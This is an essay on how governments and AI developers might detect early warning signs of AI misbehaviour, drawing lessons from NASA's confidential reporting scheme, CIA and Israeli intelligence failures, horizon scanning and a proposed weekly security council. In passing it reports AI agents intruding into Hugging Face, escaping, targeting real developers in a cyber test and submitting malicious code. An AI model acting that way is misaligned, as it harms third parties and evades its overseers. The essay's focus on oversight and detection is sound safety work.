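Outsiders often had the first evidence in 2026. A maintainer saw the malicious code, the police received the tip, and Hugging Face contained an intrusion by OpenAI's agents several days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. Nobody had asked any of them to watch for AI misbehaviour.

Since 1976 NASA has collected this kind of report through a confidential scheme that lets American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe anything that worried them in their own words. Regulators generally waive penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional mistake. NASA has received well over a million reports, and analysts use them to send out alerts about hazards that nobody had listed. The reports cannot show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them. Experts also have to read them all.

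An AI version would need an open question, such as "What happened that you did not expect?", alongside the legal categories. The incident laws in California and New York mostly cover defined kinds of harm, and a spam tip would probably not qualify. An open question would also draw a large number of trivial reports, many about chatbots getting facts wrong. Staff could sort these with AI, but they should read a random sample themselves in case the AI discards something important.

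Publishing reports can also prompt other organisations to look for similar surprises. OpenAI's account of its agents' escape prompted Anthropic to search its own records in July. AISI later reviewed about 40,000 of its past test transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Outsiders and horizon scanning

Analysts who work together for years tend to stop questioning the assumptions they share. In its review of the Iranian revolution, the CIA found that its political analysts had few close contacts with academics or colleagues in other agencies, and rarely talked in depth with the economists in a sister office in the same building. When several of them drafted a joint estimate, they mostly combined their separate sections and argued about wording. The reviewers wanted analysts to have regular contact with outside experts and something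 like academic peer review, but noted that many analysts and managers seemed to find peer review threatening.

They also acknowledged that the dominant view is usually correct, so most efforts to consider alternatives will bring no direct benefit, but that an organisation has to reward those efforts anyway. Outside experts had missed much of what was happening in Iran too.

In AI, outsiders have a better record so far. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, before METR had reviewed anything, because having to hand over the records made the company check them. Vaid, who works at Harvard Business School, drew on social psychology research on how people behave after seeing others break a rule. A programmer testing one model at a time would have had less reason to consider that research. The main drawback of using outsiders is the risk to confidentiality. METR's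 agreement gives it access to Anthropic's staff and private records for an initial eight weeks, which a company would not offer to every outsider with a promising idea.

Horizon scanning is a more formal way to look for neglected subjects. Officials collect early signs of change, imagine what could follow and decide what deserves attention. Its record is mixed. Britain's public register of national risks listed new infectious diseases separately from influenza in 2017, but suggested that an outbreak might kill up to 100 people. The country's COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The scanners had identified the right general danger but badly misjudged its size, and officials planned around influenza. Horizon scanning is inexpensive, and it probably helps most when somebody turns its results into a question that someone is responsible for answering,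 rather than leaving them as a list.

### Putting a date on answers

AISI's outdated judgement about internet access is a good argument for expiry dates. The requirement for automated research had an expiry date, but answers need one even more than questions do, because people base other decisions on an answer and forget that it was about an older model.

A calendar date is a poor expiry rule when models improve unevenly. The answer "Internet access is acceptable in this test" could instead expire when testers receive a model that scores clearly higher on hacking tasks than any they had when they decided. Expiry ensures that somebody looks at the question again, but it also creates repeated work, and staff may start renewing answers without reading them. AISI might have done exactly that in July.

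Expiry can also remove a question too soon. Monitoring a quiet subject will always seem safe to stop, which is how intelligence services lose sources they later need. When a question expires, its owner should therefore have to give a reason whether they drop it or keep it.

### Why Israel's devil's advocates did not prevent 2023

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its own conclusions. Israelis often call it *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". In 2007 Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, gave an admiring description of the unit's work. Experienced officers wrote papers that disputed the analysts' judgements or explored unlikely disasters, and the papers went to all the main decision-makers. Even with this unit, Israel was surprised by Hamas in 2023. Whatever the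 unit wrote about Gaza that year did not change the prevailing belief that Hamas was deterred.

One reason is that officers whose job is to dispute every important judgement will do so whether it is right or wrong, so their disagreement is not evidence that the judgement is wrong. If the main view is right nine times in ten, a minister who always followed these devil's advocates would be wrong nine times in ten, and would soon treat their papers as a formality.

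Experiments suggest the same thing. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which they had told someone to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to think of more original ideas, while assigned dissent tended to make them think of more reasons for what they already believed.

Sceptics also cannot argue from information that nobody collected. Once the signals unit had stopped listening to Hamas's radios, they had no recent recordings to cite. Israel did have a sincere dissenter, the analyst who warned about Hamas's exercise, but a colonel dismissed the warning. An official unit of sceptics could even make such dismissals easier, because managers can tell themselves that somebody else is already checking their assumptions, though there is no proof that this happened in Israel.

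A developer or government institute could make better use of devil's advocates by choosing people who already disagree. Before a company decides that a model has not crossed a threshold, it could ask the employee who most doubts this to write the opposing case, then send both papers to whoever decides. This would take a few days of one person's time. A devil's advocate is probably most useful for challenging the question being asked rather than the answer. For example, Israel needed someone in 1973 to ask how small a war Egypt could fight, and Anthropic needed someone to ask what a model would do in an exercise it could not solve.

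### A weekly meeting about weak signals

Each warning sign in the summer of 2026 could look minor by itself. In August, Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a way to assess them together (*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Oman Observer, 2026). Every week, the US government would bring together technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true.

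After each meeting, the council would write a classified assessment covering the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge and the steps to take. The council would send it to one White House official with the power to order more tests, start an emergency response or alert the president. Easterly argues that this would need no new agency or law.

This is the best safeguard for connecting information that different organisations hold. The standing question is deliberately broad, so a strange event does not have to match anything on a list. A council can also report a frightening possibility that most of its members doubt, unlike the weekly committee that watched for a Soviet attack, whose members had to agree on a conclusion. Naming one responsible official deals with the problem Davis saw in 2001, when leaders received a general warning and did too little.

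The council would be wrong nearly every week. If each week's worst scenario had a 1% chance of being true, the official would see a true one about once every two years. The official would lose patience unless the recommended steps were usually small, such as one extra test or a phone call to another laboratory. Each assessment should also include the odds that the scenario is true.

Membership is also a problem. Company leaders would help judge their own companies' incidents, which they have a reason to describe as isolated mistakes. Much of the important evidence in 2026 came from outside the proposed group, including from a British institute, a business school and a city police force. The council would need a way for outsiders to submit evidence.

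There is little evidence yet on whether it would work. Easterly's precedent is a CISA programme in which technology companies and officials share information about cyber threats and plan defences. Easterly calls the programme imperfect and hard, but says it showed that fierce competitors will cooperate on security. Easterly ran CISA, so this is an assessment of her own agency's work. The programme also dealt with attackers whom all the companies wanted to stop, and companies may be less open about faults in their own products.

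### Warning everyone at once

A public warning can reach people who don't see secret assessments, such as the maintainer of a small software project. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a public warning (Euronews, *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn*, 2026). It was a strategic warning in Davis's sense.

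"Months, not years" is too vague to meet the standards of an intelligence requirement. It is unclear what would prove it wrong, and a company director could agree with it fully and still do nothing. Public warnings also lose their effect if agencies issue them often, and they give opponents some idea of what the agencies know.

Ordinary precautions can help with a surprise nobody predicted. AISI advises organisations to take precautions such as keeping up basic cybersecurity and checking code from outsiders. Similar precautions limited the damage in July. The maintainer reviewed the malicious code before accepting it, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. Neither needed to know that the attacker was an AI taking a test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.
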